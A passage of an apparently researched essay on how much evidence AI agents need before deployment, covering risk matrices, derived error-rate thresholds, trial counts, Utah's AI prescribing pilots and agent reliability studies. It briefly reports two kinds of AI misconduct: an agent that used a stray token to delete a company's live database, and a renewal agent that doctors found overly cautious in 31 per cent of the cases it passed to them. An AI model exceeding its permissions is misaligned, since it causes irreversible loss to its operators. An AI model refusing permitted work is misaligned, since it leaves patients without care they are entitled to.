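Better agreement would not make the matrix accurate. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the coarse categories in matrices of probability and severity can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A matrix of influence and consequence has both problems.

On Goodin and Taskin's grid, a use with low influence and high consequence would be rated 3, or medium, and so would a use with high influence and low consequence. In the first, other checks might catch nearly all of the model's errors, so that an error has only a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a wrong decision, but that decision would cost $1,000,000. In the second, an error might have a 50 per cent chance of causing a wrong decision, which would cost $100.

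0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000

0.5 × $100 = $50

An error in the first use costs 20 times as much on average as an error in the second, but the company would gather the same amount of evidence for both.

The matrix can also rank models in the wrong order, so that a company demands stronger evidence for a model whose errors do far less damage on average. Suppose a company rates influence as low if under 10 per cent of a model's errors lead to a wrong decision and as high if over 50 per cent do. It rates any loss above $100,000 as a high consequence. For one model, 9 per cent of errors lead to a wrong decision, and each wrong decision costs $10 million. This model is medium risk, and its average error costs $900,000. For another, 60 per cent of errors lead to a wrong decision, and each wrong decision costs $110,000. This model is high risk, although its average error costs only $66,000.

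The problem here is mostly that the top category has no upper limit, so it groups $110,000 with $10 million. More categories would help somewhat, but NASA's five levels have the same weakness at the top. In NASA's cost example, any overrun above 15 per cent of a programme's budget counts as catastrophic, whether 16 per cent or 160 per cent.

A further objection is that the ratings give only an order. A high consequence could be three times as bad as a low one or ten thousand times as bad. If low, medium and high are numbered 1, 2 and 3, every cell in Goodin and Taskin's grid equals the sum of the two ranks minus one, so medium influence with medium consequence ties with low influence and high consequence. If the ranks were multiplied instead, the first pair would score 4 and the second 3. Because the ranks give only an order, there is no good reason to prefer adding to multiplying.

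Elsewhere in its standard, NASA rates a model separately on factors such as validation and data quality, with levels that can run from 0 to 4, and warns against combining the results. The colours in its matrix don't follow from adding or multiplying ranks either, so NASA seems to have judged each cell individually. That avoids false arithmetic, but the categories are still coarse.

### What the matrix is for

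One could reply that the matrix is meant to start a discussion with the regulator and help a company decide where to put the most effort, not to measure risk. The guidance documents mostly support this reading. EMA describes the table in which companies record their ratings as a communication tool. FDA expects to give feedback on both the risk rating and the plan for gathering evidence, and strongly encourages companies to come to it early. It may ask for minimal information about a low-risk model, and for everything on its list and more about a high-risk one.

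Another point in the reply's favour is that Cox's objection is easiest to illustrate with exact probabilities, which companies seldom have before testing. Someone who puts the chance of a wrong decision at 0.1 per cent may be guessing, and multiplying that guess by $1,000,000 gives a figure that looks more reliable than it is. Readers can at least see that a rating of "low" with a written reason is a judgement.

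This seems a good defence for Drug A. FDA's experts can question the sponsor's ratings, and if the matrix puts the model in the wrong cell, the two sides can correct it before the trial begins. The defence is weaker when there is no discussion. Companies that use AI to monitor side effects after a drug goes on sale, for example, may complete all seven steps without consulting FDA early. A software company that deploys a coding agent usually has no regulator to consult. The people who rate the agent may also want to launch it, and the level they choose is then final.

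The reply also doesn't fully answer the problem of misordered risks, because a company that uses the matrix only to direct effort still needs the order to be roughly right. If it has even rough figures, it can calculate the average cost of an error alongside the risk level. When a medium-risk use is far more costly than a high-risk one, as in the example above, the company should direct its effort according to the cost rather than the risk level.

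### What the matrix leaves out for agents

An assessor fills in the matrix for one decision at a time, and an agent may make thousands a day. The earlier example of an agent answering billing questions showed how small losses add up. Repetition also makes rare losses likely. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, which is 1,000 errors. If each error independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss, the chance of at least one such loss is:

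1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

Low influence can be an accurate rating for each decision and still give a misleading picture of the deployment.

Detectability is not rated separately, but it can affect both the influence and consequence ratings. If people notice an agent's error before anyone acts on it, the agent has less influence on the decision. If they notice it later, but in time to undo the damage, the consequence is smaller. An assessor could easily count the same error check under both ratings, or leave it out of both by assuming it was counted under the other. The company should record when it expects to notice an error, and count the check only toward the rating it affects at that point.

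The last omission is correlation between errors. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1 per cent chance per day of making a mistake that costs $1,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a day. If the copies fail independently, the company rarely loses more than $20,000 in a day. But the copies may share a model, a set of instructions and a database. In the extreme case they all fail together, and the company loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $1,000,000 on the other.

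Both cases have the same expected loss and fall in the same cell of the matrix. Human staff make shared mistakes too, for instance when they all follow the same bad manual, but copies of one agent have much more in common than a thousand employees do. Separate checks on each decision would help only if they did not share the agent's fault. The company could also update ten copies first and wait a few days before updating the rest, which would limit the loss from a fault in the new version to $10,000 a day during the trial.

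## From a risk level to an evidence threshold

A company whose agent is rated high risk knows to gather a lot of evidence about it, but not when it has enough. The evidence threshold is the amount and quality of evidence a system needs before anyone may use it for a task. V&V 40 and FDA's 2025 draft describe the kinds of evidence in some detail, but neither turns a risk level into a number, so a company that wants one has to derive it.

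### Credibility factors

V&V 40 divides the work of establishing credibility into factors and describes levels of rigor for each. The published standard has 13 factors. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, which the committee prepared while drafting the standard, lists 12. Some factors concern the program itself, such as whether the code solves its equations correctly. Others concern the experiment that engineers compare it with, such as how tightly they controlled the test conditions. Another is how well the tests match the context of use.

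Each factor has several levels. For sensitivity to inputs, the lowest level is no analysis. At the middle level, engineers vary the inputs they expect to matter, and at the top level they vary every input across the full range expected in the context of use. The company chooses a target level for each factor that suits the model risk and justifies its choices in a plan.

The levels for comparing outputs transfer fairly well to agents. The table shows ASME's levels next to an invented equivalent for the agent that triages side-effect reports.

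| Level | Simulation | Triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Engineers compare the results by eye. | A specialist reads some of the agent's ratings and finds them sensible. |
| Second | They measure the difference between each simulated result and the matching experiment. | The company counts how often the agent and a specialist rate the same report differently. |
| Third | They include the uncertainty in the experiment or the simulation. | It also repeats runs on the same report to see how much the agent varies. |
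| Highest | They include the uncertainty in both. | It also has two specialists rate each report separately to see how often they disagree. |

Disagreement between specialists affects how a company should interpret the agent's score. If two specialists disagree on 8 per cent of reports, an agent that disagrees with one of them on 8 per cent may be no worse than the other specialist.

Other factors transfer badly to AI agents. A language model has no governing equations for an engineer to justify, and no factor covers an agent's tools or permissions. The levels also measure how rigorous the testing is, not how well the agent performs. A company could reach the top level on every factor, find that its agent is wrong a third of the time, and have no rule for deciding whether that is too often. In the blood pump example, the researchers had to take their limit for hemolysis from a pump already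 on the market.

### FDA's steps 4 to 7

In step 4 of FDA's method, the company writes a credibility assessment plan, which should describe the model, the data behind it, the training and the evaluation. The test data should be independent of the development data, for instance from a different clinical trial or health system. The company should also describe how good the reference method that supplied the "right" answers is, and give a confidence interval for every performance estimate.

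If the model was pre-trained, FDA's list includes the dataset used. Most companies that build agents will struggle to provide this, because a company that builds on a commercial language model usually can't find out. Covington describes a partial remedy that FDA's device centre floated in August 2026. Model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and device makers could refer to it with permission. Device makers would still have to evaluate the finished product themselves.

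The company carries out the plan in step 5. In step 6 it writes a report on the results and on any departures from the plan, which it either submits or keeps ready for an inspection. In step 7, the company or FDA may conclude that the evidence falls short for the level of risk. FDA lists five possible outcomes:

1. The company adds other types of evidence, which lowers the model's influence.
2. It tests more rigorously or adds development data.
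3. It introduces controls that reduce the risk.
4. It changes the modelling approach.
5. It rejects the context of use or revises it.

If a triage agent misses too many serious reports, the company could have a nurse skim the routine queue every evening, give the agent examples of the reports it missed, or add a fixed rule that any report mentioning a hospital is urgent. The company could also switch to another language model or restrict the agent to reports from health professionals. The nurse's review, the fixed rule and the restriction don't change the underlying model, and they are often quicker than improving it.

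### Risk levels without numbers

FDA's draft says that performance criteria should be "more stringent" for high-risk models than for low-risk ones, but not how much more. According to Covington, the August 2026 paper on generative AI in devices suggests scaling the evidence to a device's risk but does not describe the scrutiny FDA might expect for each region of its risk grid. Lenz notes that FDA asks for advice on sample sizes but doesn't discuss how companies should set acceptance criteria for products whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks that question should arguably come before any discussion of risk.

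FDA has a fair reason for not setting a single error rate for "high risk". Its draft covers everything from animal studies to filling lines, and one rate would be far too strict for some uses and too lax for others. Engineers in other fields have still attached numbers to levels. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, defines four safety integrity levels and ties each to a range of failure rates.

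| Safety integrity level | Chance of dangerous failure when the system is occasionally needed | Dangerous failures per hour when it works continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These rates are a limited precedent for AI. Engineers can use the records of thousands of identical relays to estimate how often one fails, but software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes. IEC 61508 therefore mostly prescribes development and testing methods for software, with stricter ones at higher levels, instead of a measured failure rate. Level 3 still has a defined meaning, which FDA's "high" lacks.

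Engineers choose the level based on how much a safety system must reduce a risk to make it tolerable, and the same reasoning gives a number for an agent.

### Deriving a maximum error rate

The calculation starts from the harm that people are willing to tolerate and works back to the agent's errors:

maximum error rate = tolerable harms per year ÷ (decisions per year × share of errors not caught × chance that an uncaught error harms)

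Suppose an agent renews 10,000 prescriptions a year (all numbers here are invented). Doctors and pharmacists catch half of its errors, and 1 in 100 of the errors they miss seriously harms a patient. The company and its regulator will tolerate one serious harm every ten years, or 0.1 a year.

0.1 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.002 = 0.2%

The agent may therefore make at most 2 errors in every 1,000 renewals. The share of errors not caught corresponds to model influence, and the chance of harm to decision consequence. The number of decisions is not in FDA's matrix, but it affects the maximum error rate as much as the other two quantities do. At 100,000 renewals a year, the maximum would fall to 2 errors in every 10,000.

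No calculation can supply the tolerable number of harms, but one way to choose it is to compare the agent with the people who do the job now. If doctors' renewals seriously harmed one patient a year at the same volume, a limit of 0.1 would hold the agent to a standard ten times stricter. Some people would accept an agent that matched the doctors, especially where patients can't easily see one. Others would want it to be safer than the doctors, because one faulty agent could repeat its mistake across a whole state. FDA's draft leaves this choice to discussion between the company and the agency, but the discussion would be clearer if somebody wrote the number down.

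The chance that an uncaught error does harm is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, because few companies have tracked the consequences of enough errors. If that chance were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 100, the maximum error rate would drop from 0.2 to 0.04 per cent. The share of errors not caught is easier to measure, by planting errors and counting how many are missed.

The company also has to define an error before it counts any. For renewals, an error might be a renewal that two doctors with the full medical record would both have refused.

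### From an error rate to a number of trials

How many trials would show that the agent's error rate is below 0.2 per cent? If the true rate were exactly 0.2 per cent, the chance of getting through n trials without an error would be 0.998ⁿ. The company wants n to be large enough that an agent this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 1,497

After 1,497 error-free trials, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.2 per cent. The number of error-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the maximum rate. A maximum of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 trials, and 0.001 per cent requires about 300,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the company would divide 4.6 by the rate instead, which gives about 2,300 trials for 0.2 per cent.

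Each trial is a complete run on a new case. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work, neither of which a company can take for granted.

The company needs more error-free trials if reviewers catch fewer of the agent's errors. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the commands. If doctors and pharmacists caught the same share of the agent's errors instead of half, the maximum error rate would fall to about 0.12 per cent and the company would need about 2,600 error-free trials.

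### When the agent makes mistakes

The agent can still pass if it makes an error during testing, but the company then needs to run more trials. To show an error rate below 0.2 per cent, the company needs about 2,370 trials with one error and about 3,150 with two.

The company should decide how many errors to allow before testing starts. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, a quarter of the acceptable rate, has only a 47 per cent chance of completing 1,497 trials without an error. It has a 79 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,150 trials that allows two errors. The longer test costs more but is much less likely to reject a good agent.

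After a failed test, the company will want to fix the fault and try again. But the repaired agent is a different system, and the earlier version's successes count towards its record only if the repair left everything else unchanged. That is hard to show for a language model, because a new sentence in the instructions can alter its behaviour on unrelated cases. The company should therefore restart the test with new cases.

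Repeated attempts also give a bad agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.2 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the error-free test. If the company makes ten trivial changes and tests the agent on new cases each time, the chance of at least one pass is 40 per cent. FDA asks companies to report departures from their plans, which would help a reviewer notice repeated attempts, but the draft has no rule for a model that passes only at the tenth attempt. The simplest rule would require companies to disclose every attempt.

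### Failures too rare to test for

The number of trials needed grows as the tolerable failure rate shrinks, and at some point no company can run them all. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* about systems such as aircraft software that must fail less often than about once in a billion hours. To show that a system meets this standard with 95 per cent confidence, a company would have to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

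Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that the others can outvote one version's mistake. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and a company could confirm independence at such low failure rates only by running the impossibly long test it was trying to avoid.

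Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that adding other evidence to the test results, such as a careful development process or good experience with similar products, helps, but not nearly enough. They also gave a rule that if people know only that a system has run for a period without failure, it has roughly an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. By this rule, a renewal agent with 1,500 error-free trials has about a 50 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in its next 1,500.

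Aircraft software has a very good record, but that record came from decades of flights. Before the first flight, engineers relied on their confidence in the design, the process and the backups. Few agents come with comparable evidence about how they were designed, because developers train language models rather than specify their behaviour line by line.

Most agents don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours. How soon they reach the limits of testing depends on the task.

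### Four tasks compared

The table applies the calculation to four tasks, with every input assumed for illustration. Coding a side-effect report means translating a patient's words, such as "my heart was racing", into a standard medical term. For the database agent, the harm is that of the worst action its permissions allow.

| Task | Harm counted | Tolerable harms a year | Decisions a year | Errors not caught | Uncaught errors that harm | Maximum error rate | Error-free trials |
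|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | A team wastes a month on a needless study | 1 | 2,000 | 50% | 2% | 5% | 59 |
| Coding side-effect reports | A serious report reaches FDA late | 1 | 20,000 | 50% | 1% | 1% | 299 |
| Renewing prescriptions | A patient comes to serious harm | 0.1 | 10,000 | 50% | 1% | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| Changing a live database | The company permanently loses data | 0.01 | 5,000 | 100% | 20% | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

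A researcher who needs an hour to check a summary against the paper could finish 59 in under two weeks. If a doctor takes ten minutes to check a renewal, 1,497 renewals take about 250 hours, which a company can easily afford. At a maximum rate of 0.01 per cent, the company would need 30,000 trials and 5,000 hours of a doctor's time. A large drug company could pay for that, but a start-up probably couldn't. At around this rate, most companies can no longer meet the threshold for tasks that need expert checking.

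The company can't practically reach the database threshold through supervised real work, because 300,000 changes would take 60 years at 5,000 a year. Simulation looks more feasible. If each run takes five minutes and a script can check whether the data survived, a thousand copies of the agent could finish in 25 hours. But it would be hard to invent 300,000 different situations that resemble real ones. For instance, a simulation built from PocketOS's own description of its systems would probably have left out the stray token that the agent used to delete the live database.

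Changing the other quantities in the formula is usually easier. Suppose the company installs a separate program that blocks 90 per cent of the agent's mistaken changes. It also adds a 48-hour undo period and tested backups, so only 1 per cent of the remaining errors cause permanent loss.

0.01 ÷ (5,000 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.002 = 0.2%

The agent now needs the same 1,497 error-free trials as the renewal agent. The company also has to test the safeguards, but this takes only 328 more trials. If the program blocks 29 planted errors out of 29, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it blocks at least 90 per cent of such errors. If staff undo 299 mistaken changes out of 299, the company can be equally confident that fewer than 1 per cent of mistaken changes would be permanent. In total, the company needs 1,825 trials instead of 300,000.

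The saving depends on the agent and its safeguards failing independently, an assumption that Butler and Finelli distrusted. If the agent's worst mistakes are also the ones the program tends to let through, the loss will come sooner than calculated. The company's confidence that all three results hold at once is also somewhat below 95 per cent. Even so, this approach seems a much better use of its time than trying to prove that an agent almost never makes a mistake.

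### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing several AI systems that prescribe medicine. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had added three AI pilots by early October 2026, including one for acne treatments and one for refills. In the acne pilot and an earlier one for renewals, supervision loosens in stages as cases accumulate. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. FDA's method therefore doesn't govern the pilots, but their stages still work as evidence thresholds, because each sets how many cases a doctor checks before the agent gets more freedom.

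The earlier pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose agent renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 permitted drugs. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the agent checks the patient's identity, the label on the old prescription and a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. It can't prescribe controlled substances or change a dose, and it passes unclear cases to a doctor.

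The acne pilot began in October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose app issues first prescriptions for treatments that patients apply to the skin. As Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, the app examines photos of the face, asks for a medical history and calculates a severity score. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne treatments |
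|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Doctors stay involved in the first 100 prescriptions |
| 2 | The company checks 10% of cases | The agent prescribes, and doctors review each case afterwards, up to the 500th |
| 3 | The company checks a random sample | Doctors check a sample |

If doctors found no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 3 per cent. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm an error could do. A wrong acne cream usually does much less harm than a wrong heart medicine, so 0.6 per cent may well be acceptable for acne cream. With five errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could be as high as 10 per cent, so a stage needs a limit on errors as well as a number of cases.

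Published accounts differ on the length of Doctronic's first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's draft agreement has a doctor review renewals for the first 250 patients, but the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says the review covers the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. With 250 error-free cases in a class, the company could put the error rate for that class below 1.2 per cent, whereas 250 patients spread across all 191 drugs would average little more than one per drug.

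After seven months, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage. In May, the state published results for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of these recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

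The 97 per cent figure makes the agent look slightly better than it should. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Second doctors overruled the first in about two-thirds of those cases, which suggests that doctors often disagree on such cases. Some second doctors would presumably have questioned renewals that the first doctor had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked about a new medicine, they might have had no way to know about it. The state has started an independent review.

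Neither account gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If there had been 250 requests, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor would have supported. The true rate of such cases could then be as high as 6 per cent. This evidence doesn't show that the agent is unsafe, because a request for more information is not the same as a harmful renewal, but it is much too weak to show an error rate below 0.2 per cent.

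In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses of cases where the agent and doctors disagreed, which it gave to the office, put the risk at minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought harm to ordinary users unlikely. The lack of incidents is reassuring but weak evidence of safety. On the assumptions in the table, even an agent that was wrong 10 per cent of the time would cause only 0.125 serious harms on average in 250 cases. Doctors were also still approving every renewal, which should have prevented some of those harms.

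When the agent did not recommend renewal, it passed the case to a doctor. The doctors thought it was overly cautious in 31 per cent of these cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. But the state, in results quoted by TechTarget, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If the company makes that change, the results so far will be less useful, because they came from a version that left the difficult cases to doctors.

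The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected to the process. In April, it wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the system rigorously before launch. Both can be right, because even if a private review is careful, outsiders don't learn from it what standard the agent had to meet.

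### Evidence before and after release

In its 2025 draft, FDA already expects companies to gather some evidence after release, in addition to the evidence they gather beforehand. It tells them to monitor a model's performance for as long as they use it, decide in advance what would trigger a retest, and repeat some of the steps after a significant change. In August 2026, the device centre went further and asked, in Covington's summary, whether greater uncertainty before release could be acceptable if the company monitors the product well afterwards.

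The case for this is strongest when errors are rare. A renewal agent handles 10,000 real requests a year, including combinations of medicines and illnesses that a test writer would never think of. Real use can also reveal a gradual decline in performance, which no test before release can do. And if the agent works, every month of extra testing leaves some patients without medicine they should have had. Doctronic told the state in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The argument for avoiding delay is sound, though the company has an obvious interest in making it.

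However, the first patients bear the risk of finding out whether the agent works. Monitoring also tends to weaken over time, because a company with its product already on the market has little reason to look hard for faults. In commentary described by TechTarget, health policy scholar Michelle Mello warns that companies may significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data from after release to settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Lenz adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

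How far monitoring can replace testing depends largely on how many errors a company would see before one did serious harm. On the assumptions in the table, the renewal agent makes about 200 errors for each serious harm. If doctors check a random 10 per cent of cases, their sample will include about 20 of those errors. Even if they notice only half, they will find about ten, which is plenty of warning. For the database agent, one in five errors causes a permanent loss. A 10 per cent sample would contain, on average, half an error for each loss, so the company would probably learn about the problem from the loss itself. Monitoring can therefore replace some testing for the renewal agent, but hardly any for the database agent unless the company first adds the undo period and the other safeguards.

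Companies can often get realistic evidence without taking the risk. One method FDA is considering, according to Lenz, is shadow deployment, in which software works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. Suppose a clinic network already handles 10,000 renewal requests a year. The agent could process the same requests while doctors made every decision, and the company would have 1,497 cases to compare in less than two months. When evidence is this easy to collect, it is hard to justify releasing the agent without it. Shadow deployment is less helpful for a service like Nolla's, which aims to reach people who would otherwise not see a doctor, because there may be no existing decisions to compare. Shadow deployment also can't show how patients respond to the agent's actions.

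Frequent updates also make it harder to gather enough evidence after release. If doctors check 10 per cent of 10,000 renewals a year, they check 250 every three months. Even if they found no errors in those 250, they could conclude only that the error rate was below 1.2 per cent, six times the 0.2 per cent maximum. A company that replaced the underlying model every three months would have to start counting again each time, and could run the agent for years without reaching the threshold. It would need to fully test each new version before release, or check many more renewals afterwards.

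## Whether test results hold for an agent at work

A prescription-renewal agent that completes 1,497 trials without an error has met its threshold, but that record helps predict how the agent will treat next month's patients only if each trial added new evidence and the agent behaves at work as it did in the test. It also matters whether anyone changes the agent or tries to trick it after the test. Agents often fail to meet these conditions, which a camera that checks vials mostly meets, though some of the problems are easy to fix.

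### Repeated runs on the same scenarios

Suppose a company writes 50 test scenarios and runs its agent 20 times on each. It has 1,000 runs, but runs on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, because whatever makes the scenario hard is there every time. Statisticians adjust for this with a standard formula:

equivalent independent runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × correlation)

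The correlation is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help to predict another on the same scenario, and 1 if all runs on a scenario end the same way. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 95 independent ones:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

The table shows how the value of 1,000 runs depends on the number of scenarios, again with a correlation of 0.5.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs |
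|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 |
| 50 | 20 | 95 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |

Extra repeats soon add little, because at this correlation 50 scenarios can never give more information than 100 independent runs, however often the company repeats them. If all 1,000 runs were free of errors, the company could put an upper limit of roughly 3 per cent on the error rate. Error-free runs on 1,000 different cases would lower that limit to 0.3 per cent. These limits are approximate, because the formula was designed for averages and not for very rare errors. Without any failures to compare, the company also couldn't estimate the correlation from these runs. It would have to use a value from an earlier version of the agent that sometimes failed.

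A correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same task is not especially pessimistic. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, runs each agent six times on each of its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation was about 0.67, and six runs on one task gave about as much information as 1.4 runs on different tasks.

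More testing fixes this problem if the company adds new cases instead of repeating old ones. The company can test the agent that triages side-effect reports on old reports, using each one once, but someone has to invent scenarios for the agent that changes a live database. If a program generates 1,000 scenarios from ten templates, and the agent's mistakes depend mainly on the template, the company effectively has closer to ten scenarios than 1,000.

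### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

Running an agent on the same task several times is still the only way to find out how consistent it is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs of each agent on every task. It used two benchmarks, one with 165 general tasks involving web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and one with 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, so much of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware.

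They calculated a consistency score for each task:

consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent's consistency score is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Accuracy rose substantially over 24 months, but overall reliability, which also covered robustness and how well agents predicted their own success, improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

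Whether a benchmark reveals an agent's inconsistency depends on what counts as a pass. Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of success on every task. Given five attempts at each, it will succeed at least once on 99 per cent of tasks, but all five times on only 8 per cent. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 60 per cent on both measures.

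Inconsistency is less of a problem than these figures suggest for a company that wants to meet an error threshold. If the company runs the agent once on each of 1,497 new cases, the measured error rate already includes errors that the agent makes on some runs but not others. Inconsistent errors are also easier to correct. Suppose an agent gives the wrong seriousness rating to 10 per cent of side-effect reports. If the errors are random, taking the majority rating from three runs cuts the error rate to 2.8 per cent, but this doesn't help if the agent gets the same reports wrong every time. Using a majority rating also changes the agent's design, and it works only if the agent takes no action until all three runs have finished.

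If a company tries to fix a fault and reruns the failed case only once, the agent's inconsistency can make an ineffective fix look successful. An agent that fails a case in 3 runs out of 10 has a 70 per cent chance of passing the rerun even if the fix did nothing. The company needs to rerun the case several times because it wants to know whether the agent now handles that particular case.

The agent could also hand a case to a person when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and found that recent models' ratings match their average success rates better than older models' did. But a good match on average isn't enough to decide which cases need a person. If an agent succeeds in 80 cases out of 100 and reports 80 per cent confidence every time, its ratings don't help anyone find the 20 failures. Newer models' ratings were generally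 better at separating successes from failures on the airline tasks, but not on the general tasks, where some of the latest models did worse. Using confidence to decide which cases to hand over therefore seems more promising for structured jobs such as triage than for open-ended ones.

The airline results come from a small sample. The benchmark had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same task, five runs on each of the other 26 tasks give about as much information as 43 independent runs, so small differences between models are unreliable. Agents looked more accurate on the corrected set, and their confidence ratings looked better, because the full set had counted some correct answers as wrong. A company should check its own answer key before it attributes a failure to the agent.

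### How errors build up over a long task

If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, its errors are independent and it can't recover from any of them, its chance of completing a 100-step task is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, it could go wrong on only about one step in 10,000.

For most agents, 37 per cent is too low, because errors tend to cluster on difficult tasks. If the agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2 per cent of steps in the other half, its average error rate per step is still 1 per cent, but it completes about 57 per cent of tasks. Agents can also correct mistakes. If the agent in the first example noticed and fixed 90 per cent of its errors, it would complete about 90 per cent of tasks.

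Agents correct themselves best when an error message or a failed check shows that a step went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues introduced tool faults, such as failed calls, with a probability of 20 per cent, and most models did nearly as well as without them. A coding agent gets a similar signal when a software test fails. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database had no such warning, because the command went through normally. An agent that notices an error only after acting can't correct it if the action is irreversible.

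The company can redesign its tools to make more errors visible. If the triage agent searches for duplicates under a misspelled drug name, the database could return a warning that no such drug exists instead of an empty list. The agent would then have a reason to try again.

The best-known measurements of how agents perform on long tasks come from METR. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, usually by timing skilled people, and fits a curve that relates this time to the agent's chance of success. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the agent can work alone.

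The horizon depends heavily on the success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR revised its set of tasks soon afterwards, and models have improved quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

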